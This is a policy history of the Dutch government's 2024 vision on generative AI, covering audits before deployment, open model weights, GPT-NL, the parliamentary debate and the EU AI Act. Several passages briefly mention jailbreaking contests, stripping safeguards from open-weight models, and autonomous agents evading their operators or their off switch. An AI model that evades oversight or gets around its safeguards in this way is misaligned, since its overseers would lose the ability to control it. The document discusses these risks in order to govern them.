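| Audits before deployment and rules on model weights | Under way, as international advocacy | Ongoing | Foreign Affairs |
| GPT-NL and other open European models | Under way | 2023–2026 | Government-wide |
| Supervision of the AI Act | Under way | 2024–2027 | Economic Affairs and Interior, with other ministries |
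| Tests and tools from the AI validation team | New | From 2024 | Interior |
| National AI test facility | Exploration only | 2024–2025 | Government-wide |
| AI advisory body or rapid response team | Exploration only | 2023–2024 | Interior, Economic Affairs and Education |

The press release named €13.5 million that the government had already committed to GPT-NL in November 2023, and €204.5 million for AiNed from the National Growth Fund, a public investment fund. AiNed is a general programme for AI knowledge, innovation and applications, and it had been attracting researchers and supporting projects before the vision appeared. The money was listed under the heading "New Dutch government actions", but it was not a budget for the vision or for generative AI alone.

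Van Huffelen had wanted the rapid response team to be able to intervene, but it was now only a possible group of expert advisers. The Rathenau Instituut had meanwhile asked what "intervention" would mean and how the team would relate to supervisors and democratic accountability.

### Audits, model weights and openness

The most far-reaching safety proposals appear in a single entry on international cooperation, where the government argued for audits of advanced models before deployment and for rules on making the weights of large models available. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without its developer's help. The government wanted to pursue these proposals through international organisations because it could not regulate unsafe AI development abroad on its own.

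An audit before deployment could reveal, for example, that a model helps users plan cyberattacks, in time for its developer to correct this. The audit's effect depends largely on who does it and whether a model that fails can still be sold, but the government specified neither. The Rathenau Instituut was more concrete when it suggested strengthening the AI Act with a permit system, in which a supervisor has to approve an AI system beforehand.

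Rules on weights also affected the government's preference for open source. The government followed the principle "open source, unless" when buying or developing software, and the provisional position had preferred open-source AI tools for their transparency. The vision keeps this preference but adds that transparency should not compromise safety. Meta, for instance, publishes the weights of its models, which lets users adapt them but also makes it easy to remove safeguards against racism or illegal use. Someone who wants phishing emails can retrain such a model to write them. If that person used a model through a company's website instead, the company could close the account.

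Open source also provides less transparency than the name suggests. According to an appendix to the vision, a published model remains a black box, and providers differ in how much they disclose. The Rathenau Instituut considered development truly open only if anyone could see the source code, datasets and other training information. By that standard, Meta's Llama 2 was only partly open.

A developer can avoid much of the conflict between openness and safety by publishing information about the training data and the results of safety tests while keeping the weights private. Outsiders then learn more about the model without being able to remove its safeguards. But independent researchers may need the weights to study how a model works, and firms need them to run it on their own computers. Once the weights of a dangerous model are public, nobody can take them back. The government did not say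 when safety should outweigh openness, although its call for rules on large models suggests it was less concerned about small ones.

### Testing, GPT-NL and supervision

The AI validation team (*Rijks AI-validatieteam*) consisted of software engineers who would work with policymakers on public benchmarks and tools. One of its aims was to make the risks of generative AI measurable. To test for bias, for instance, an engineer could give a model the same job application under different names and compare the answers. The team could show officials that a model was unsuitable but had no power to keep it off the market. The government was still investigating whether to set up a public national test facility.

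GPT-NL was meant to reduce dependence on commercial models. Three non-profit organisations were to build it: the applied research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. They planned a language model that was in line with Dutch and European values and respected data ownership. Respecting data ownership could also address some of the copyright objections in the provisional position. Partners in health care, education, security and government services could contribute data and develop applications.

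GPT-NL's budget of €13.5 million was small for this purpose. The Rathenau Instituut put the cost of training a model with computing power similar to that of the big technology companies at close to $100 million, and the cost of keeping ChatGPT online at $700,000 a day. At that rate, GPT-NL's budget would have kept ChatGPT online for about three weeks. The vision states that in generative AI "half a system delivers much less than half the value", and it seeks the necessary scale through European cooperation. GPT-NL could be useful to a hospital that needs to know where a model's training data came from, but it was unlikely to match the leading models.

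The government planned a law appointing supervisors for the AI Act, joint guidance on the rules, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test systems with a supervisor's help. It also wanted the EU to bring AI applications under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the power of the largest online platforms. It promised to keep assessing whether supervisors had enough knowledge, staff and money, but named no extra budget. The only new action under "strong and clear supervision and enforcement" was a "continued commitment" to seeking supervisors' advice on legislation.

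### Was existing policy good enough?

The government considered its existing AI policy largely appropriate for generative AI. To support this view, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations listed the Dutch AI Coalition, AiNed, programmes for AI in education and research into secure AI. These initiatives mostly fund research and innovation or bring organisations together, so they are weak evidence that the state could protect a job applicant from a discriminatory model.

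The Rathenau Instituut saw "a real possibility" that current and proposed policies would be unable to cope with problems such as discrimination, disinformation, market power and the exploitation of workers. It doubted whether most companies had the expertise to check their own products against human rights, as the AI Act would often require. It also expected supervisory authorities to have a much heavier workload.

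The institute considered the Act's open norms a more fundamental problem. A supervisor can measure a smartphone's radiation against a fixed limit, but there is no such limit for discrimination. Someone has to decide what risk is acceptable, and to whom. Methods for detecting bias also rest on different ideas of fairness. The institute found gaps in other laws too. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health or religion, but generally not to information about a person's mood, which a chatbot can infer from a conversation.

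The Rathenau Instituut therefore wanted the government to begin by evaluating Dutch and European policy, and to make sure it could take harmful applications off the market. In the institute's *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*, research coordinator Linda Kool said that politicians had to act now, but that new policies would take time to have an effect. Until then, she said, every citizen and organisation had to consider whether they could use the technology responsibly.

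The government cited the warning in a footnote and acknowledged that its policies might fall short. It promised to keep monitoring whether laws such as the GDPR and copyright law were sufficient, but set no date for a full evaluation. The Rathenau Instituut had not done a comprehensive policy analysis either, so it could not show that existing policy would fail. But its doubts were better supported than the government's confidence, because it explained where particular laws could fall short. The government promised the House a progress report by the end of 2024, which a new cabinet would probably have to write.

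## Parliament's objections, the AI Act in force and the fate of her plans, 2024 to 2026

On 16 February 2024, eight parties in the House sent Van Huffelen written questions about the vision. Her answers, in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), are dated 27 June, five days before she left office. In between, on 22 April, she appeared before the digital affairs committee. That debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een notaoverleg* (2024), was officially about her general letters on digitalisation, but several members discussed AI. Most of the written answers give the cabinet's position and only occasionally use "I", so her April remarks are better evidence of her own views.

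### Rules beyond the AI Act

GroenLinks-PvdA, the joint group of the green and labour parties, thought AI was too risky to embrace with so little regulation. It thought the vision lacked a clear choice between opportunities and risks, and wanted far-reaching rules for the market before the country made full use of AI. It asked where the Netherlands needed national policy on top of the AI Act.

Van Huffelen replied that the Act came on top of existing laws on data protection, administrative decisions and equal treatment. She described her examples of national policy, such as the algorithm register and research labs on the ethics of AI, as "non-regulatory", and she named no gap that a Dutch law should fill. As in March 2023, she made the law sound stricter than it was, this time by writing that it required AI systems and models to be safe before they came onto the market.

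Volt, a pro-European party, asked about a possible national law requiring public bodies to register their algorithms. Van Huffelen had said in January 2023 that such a requirement could come in 2024 at the earliest. In June 2024 her ministry was still examining whether the AI Act already provided for it. Meanwhile, the ministries had agreed to have at least their high-risk algorithms in the register in 2025.

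In April, Barbara Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA raised a problem that went back to the benefits scandal. Public bodies still used algorithms to select people for fraud checks. They have to tell people how to object to a decision, but no such rule covers the earlier selection. A parent could therefore contest a demand for repayment without learning that a risk profile had led officials to their file. Kathmann and Jesse Six Dijkstra of Nieuw Sociaal Contract (NSC), a new party, tabled a motion asking the government to investigate requiring public bodies to mention the selection and its criteria in every letter with adverse consequences.

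Van Huffelen agreed that people should know when AI had played a part in a decision and whom they could call about it. But she thought the motion went too far, partly because it also provided for judges to review the selection on their own initiative. Six Dijkstra pointed out that it was only a request for an investigation. She replied that the investigation would be very extensive, and offered to look at the motion's wording with them.

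### Loss of control and extinction

Six Dijkstra had opened the April debate with a compliment for putting AI on the agenda, but his party worried most about future generations of AI. He described autonomous, self-learning agents, built into everyday systems, that could get around their safeguards, and asked what anyone could do once the big red off switch no longer worked.

Van Huffelen called what AI could already do impressive but frightening. She had no single answer, but said the government had to follow the technology very closely, implement the European rules properly and, if necessary, press the button, which "we do still have". She did not say which button she meant. The Netherlands cannot switch off a model that runs on American servers, and the AI Act only allows the European Commission to take one off the European market.

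She had attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where companies promised to open their models to outside safety research. She stressed to the committee that they would do so only "a bit more", and that by no means all of them had done so. She wanted stricter international governance through the United Nations, possibly with a scientific panel like the one on climate change, and said that the talks also covered non-proliferation.

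A motion by Six Dijkstra, co-signed by Rajkowski and by Don Ceder of the ChristenUnie, cited the risk that people would lose control of advanced autonomous systems. It asked the government to map how AI could threaten society and the democratic rule of law, and to draw up an international AI strategy for the diplomacy needed to counter disruptive systems. Van Huffelen left the decision on the motion to the House. In June she reported that work on the first request was under way. She did not mention a separate strategy, but said she had organised a consultation on democracy, human rights and the rule of law for the UN's advisory body on AI.

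Volt thought the vision paid too little attention to existential risk and asked the cabinet to add it. According to the Tweede Kamer, the written answer cited a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which a majority supposedly put the chance of human extinction above 5%. The median answer in the survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, was exactly 5%, which supports a slightly weaker claim. The cabinet acknowledged "the threats of AI systems" in the long term but noted that experts agreed little on how likely they were or when they might arise.

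Van Huffelen's answers to Leijten a year earlier had not mentioned extinction, but the cabinet now treated it as one risk among several. It argued that largely the same measures would address these risks: research into safer and more transparent models, international agreements, and monitoring of what AI systems can do. It did not promise to change the vision, because the vision already included these measures.

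The overlap is only partial. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can help against both cyberattacks and loss of control, but labelling artificial images, which helps against disinformation, does nothing to stop a system from evading its operators. The cabinet relied mainly on the AI Act's rules on systemic risks, which it read as covering existential risks. It also noted that the Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes or for research. The research exemption matters because a developer could lose control of a model before selling it.

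GroenLinks-PvdA found the vision vague about artificial general intelligence and asked whether the government was working on a strategy. The government replied that it would keep monitoring. If a model showed signs of general intelligence, its risks could count as systemic risks. The company that built the model would then have primary responsibility for dealing with them, and the Commission's AI Office would check its work.

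### Standards and supervisors

The farmers' party BBB asked how much unwanted AI could be kept out, according to experts, and what level of failure the State Secretary considered acceptable. It had noticed a contest in which people used carefully chosen prompts to get a chatbot to produce forbidden output, known as jailbreaking. Van Huffelen answered that no watertight defence existed and that an acceptable level was not easy to determine, because nobody knew how the technology would develop. In answer to GroenLinks-PvdA, she said that developers could reduce invented facts, for instance by connecting a model to a database of verified content, but could not yet prevent them altogether.

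Van Huffelen was frank about the technology, but BBB had asked for a political judgement. A supervisor deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough needs some idea of how often it is allowed to fail. The Rathenau Instituut had already warned about such open norms in the Act.

She was more specific about open source. GroenLinks-PvdA supported the principle "open source, unless" but asked when the exception applied, which the vision had left unclear. She wrote that it applied when openness reduced a system's safety too much or made misuse easier, and that organisations should consider how robust the model's safeguards against illegal content were and the setting in which they would use the model. By that test, an open-source model that helps officials simplify letters is easier to justify than one connected to critical infrastructure.

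Several parties doubted whether supervisors could cope. The VVD asked if the AP had enough capacity to enforce the GDPR. Van Huffelen did not say that it had. She replied that the AP received extra money every year, with a budget of about €41 million in 2024, and that she would raise the question in her talks with it. The Christian Democratic CDA asked how the government would evaluate supervisors' knowledge, staff and money in practice, as the vision had promised. She pointed to the periodic evaluations of independent public bodies. Those mostly assess past performance, and cannot easily establish how many AI specialists a body will need for a law that does not apply yet. She acknowledged that such specialists were scarce and in great demand.

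GroenLinks-PvdA also asked which supervisor would settle disputes when laws conflicted. None would have the final word, and supervisors would continue to make agreements among themselves, partly through a joint consultation body for algorithms and AI. In April, Valize of the PVV had complained that there were so many supervisors that people could no longer keep track of them. Van Huffelen did not plan to merge any, and said that several would probably remain active because they had to work in several areas.

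Supervisors had stronger powers where personal data was involved. Van Huffelen's own party, D66, asked how a supervisor could find out what a closed model had been trained on. She listed the AP's powers to demand information, inspect business records and enter company premises. The AI validation team could not force developers to disclose anything.

Volt claimed that the Rathenau Instituut had found existing policy inadequate. Van Huffelen rightly replied that the institute had called this only "a real possibility". But in the passage she quoted, the institute also wrote that action was therefore necessary and that politicians had to examine where policy should be stricter. She referred to the monitoring already planned in the vision and again gave no date for a full evaluation.

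### Dependence on American companies

GroenLinks-PvdA regarded the market power of a few very large companies as one of the most fundamental flaws of the digital world. It asked whether growing dependence on foreign technology companies directly contradicted the wish for strategic autonomy. The cabinet acknowledged the risk, as it had in the vision, but argued that giving up foreign models would also reduce autonomy, because Dutch and European organisations would miss out on the newest technology and others would build the innovations based on it.

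This is a reasonable argument against a boycott, but it can justify almost any amount of dependence as long as the best models are American. A ministry can use a foreign model and still limit its dependence, for instance by making sure it can switch providers. In the April debate, Van Huffelen said she wanted the next European Commission to strengthen the whole chain, from raw materials and chips to software, cloud services and data storage. She also promised Rajkowski that she would discuss European cloud services with municipalities.

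BBB asked what she was doing about barriers that kept new companies out of the market. According to the written answers, it was too early to measure them and there was "strong competition" between language models, so the cabinet had proposed no extra measures. It thought the Digital Markets Act could also apply to services that used generative AI.

D66 wanted more attention to opportunities, especially in health care, and thought the vision offered little for start-ups. Van Huffelen referred mainly to general schemes, such as tax relief for research and loans for innovation, and to the AiNed programme. Of AiNed's €204.5 million, €44 million was still conditional. When D66 asked whether a new cabinet could stop the funding, she said that conditional grants were also legally committed, but would be paid only if the programme met the conditions.

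D66 also asked what the research labs and innovation programmes had achieved, apart from partnerships. She described five labs that had started in early 2023 with more than seventy organisations, the questions they were studying and a new call for proposals. AiNed was still setting up its innovation labs. She gave no results of the kind D66 had asked for, although the labs were little more than a year old.

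NSC asked whether the country had enough data centres and grid capacity for a mature AI sector. Van Huffelen referred it to her answers to other parties, which did not settle the question. In them she wrote that AI's effect on energy demand was hard to predict and that the country would have to live with the shortage on the power grid for now. The Ministry of Economic Affairs was to commission a study that year.

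### Copyright, artists and jobs

In December 2023, uncertainty about copyright had been one of Van Huffelen's reasons for keeping officials away from public chatbots. In June 2024 she was more lenient towards developers. When GroenLinks-PvdA called scraping a proven violation of rights, she replied that this was wrong as far as copyright was concerned. European law lets anyone copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not expressly reserved the right, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. Training a model probably fell under this exception, but only the EU's Court of Justice could decide.

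The exception puts the burden on the artist. An illustrator who adds a notice to her website today can stop future copying, but the notice does not affect copies a company has already lawfully made. According to the written answers, a model also cannot be made to unlearn what it has learned. Van Huffelen thought the Act's compulsory summary of training material would help. The illustrator might learn from it that a company had used her work, but she would still have to go to court herself.

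The Socialist Party asked whether artists had enough protection. The reply described unemployment benefit and social assistance, which replace part of a lost income but don't give artists more control over their work. The party also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that AI would cause enormous unemployment if employers used it to do people's work. Van Huffelen thought the warning needed some nuance. She expected jobs to change rather than disappear in the short term and probably also the medium term.

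BBB asked what share of workers AI would affect and how many would have to retrain. The cabinet again cited the IMF's 60% figure, this time distinguishing jobs that AI might support from jobs it might replace. It could not say how many people would need retraining and was waiting for advice from the Social and Economic Council, which it expected in early 2025.

### What became of her plans

The advisory body, first planned as a rapid response team, is the clearest example of a plan that shrank. In October 2023 Van Huffelen said that the team would be able to intervene. Six months later Rajkowski observed that nothing seemed to have happened. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, Van Huffelen replied that she was setting up the body with two other ministries, that it had to comply with the law on advisory bodies, and that she did not want to take too long over it.

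In June the plan was still exploratory, and the ministries had not decided whether the body would advise the cabinet or the government more broadly. Volt asked what "intervene" meant, and the answer was that an advisory body has no power to intervene. This settled a question Van Huffelen had left open when she announced the team. It also removed much of the plan's appeal, since ministers could already ask experts for advice.

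GPT-NL was further along. Its makers were to develop the model on the national supercomputer in 2024, and the first applications could follow from 2025. The Netherlands had also joined a European consortium for language technology, through which it hoped to build on the results. The Interior Ministry was considering a contribution to a Frisian language model.

BBB asked for a list of the pilots in public services, with their designs and results, but the pilots had barely begun and the ministry was still working out what they would look like. One related project, by the Open State Foundation, was testing whether a language model could find information in parliamentary papers without making things up. Van Huffelen hoped to complete it before the summer. On the other pilots, she referred the House to the progress report, still due at the end of 2024. By then someone else would be responsible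 for it. In April she had advised that the next cabinet should have a minister for digitalisation with "more teeth" and more powers than she had.

BBB also wanted to see the guidelines that officials were using. Van Huffelen pointed to her provisional position, said that several ministries were writing their own rules, and promised a government-wide guide after the summer. In April 2025 her successor, Zsolt Szabó, sent the House a new position and a government-wide guide, according to Rijksoverheid's *Aanbiedingsbrief bij Overheidsbreed standpunt voor de inzet van generatieve AI*. Unlike her rules, Szabó's position was meant for government organisations in general, including municipalities. The guide covered the technological, organisational, ethical and legal conditions for using generative AI.

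### The AI Act in force

The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 21 May. In the April debate, Van Huffelen had called the Act an important step. She also mentioned the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which she said would bind Canada and the United States too, although a treaty binds only the countries that have ratified it. In her June answers, she wrote that the Act's adoption was "of great importance" because unrestrained scraping could put pressure on copyright.

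The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The prohibitions applied first, after six months. In June 2024 Van Huffelen expected the requirements for high-risk systems to follow after 24 or 36 months, depending on the type. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these requirements.

National supervisors need a Dutch law to give them their powers. She expected it to go to the House in 2025, after a public consultation, but could not yet say which supervisors it would name. Supervisors that already inspected products such as lifts and toys would also check the AI in them, and she thought it logical for existing supervisors in fields like education and recruitment to supervise AI there too.

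The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which she had defended in October 2023, so they do not depend on that law. They have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself, order the provider to reduce a systemic risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market.
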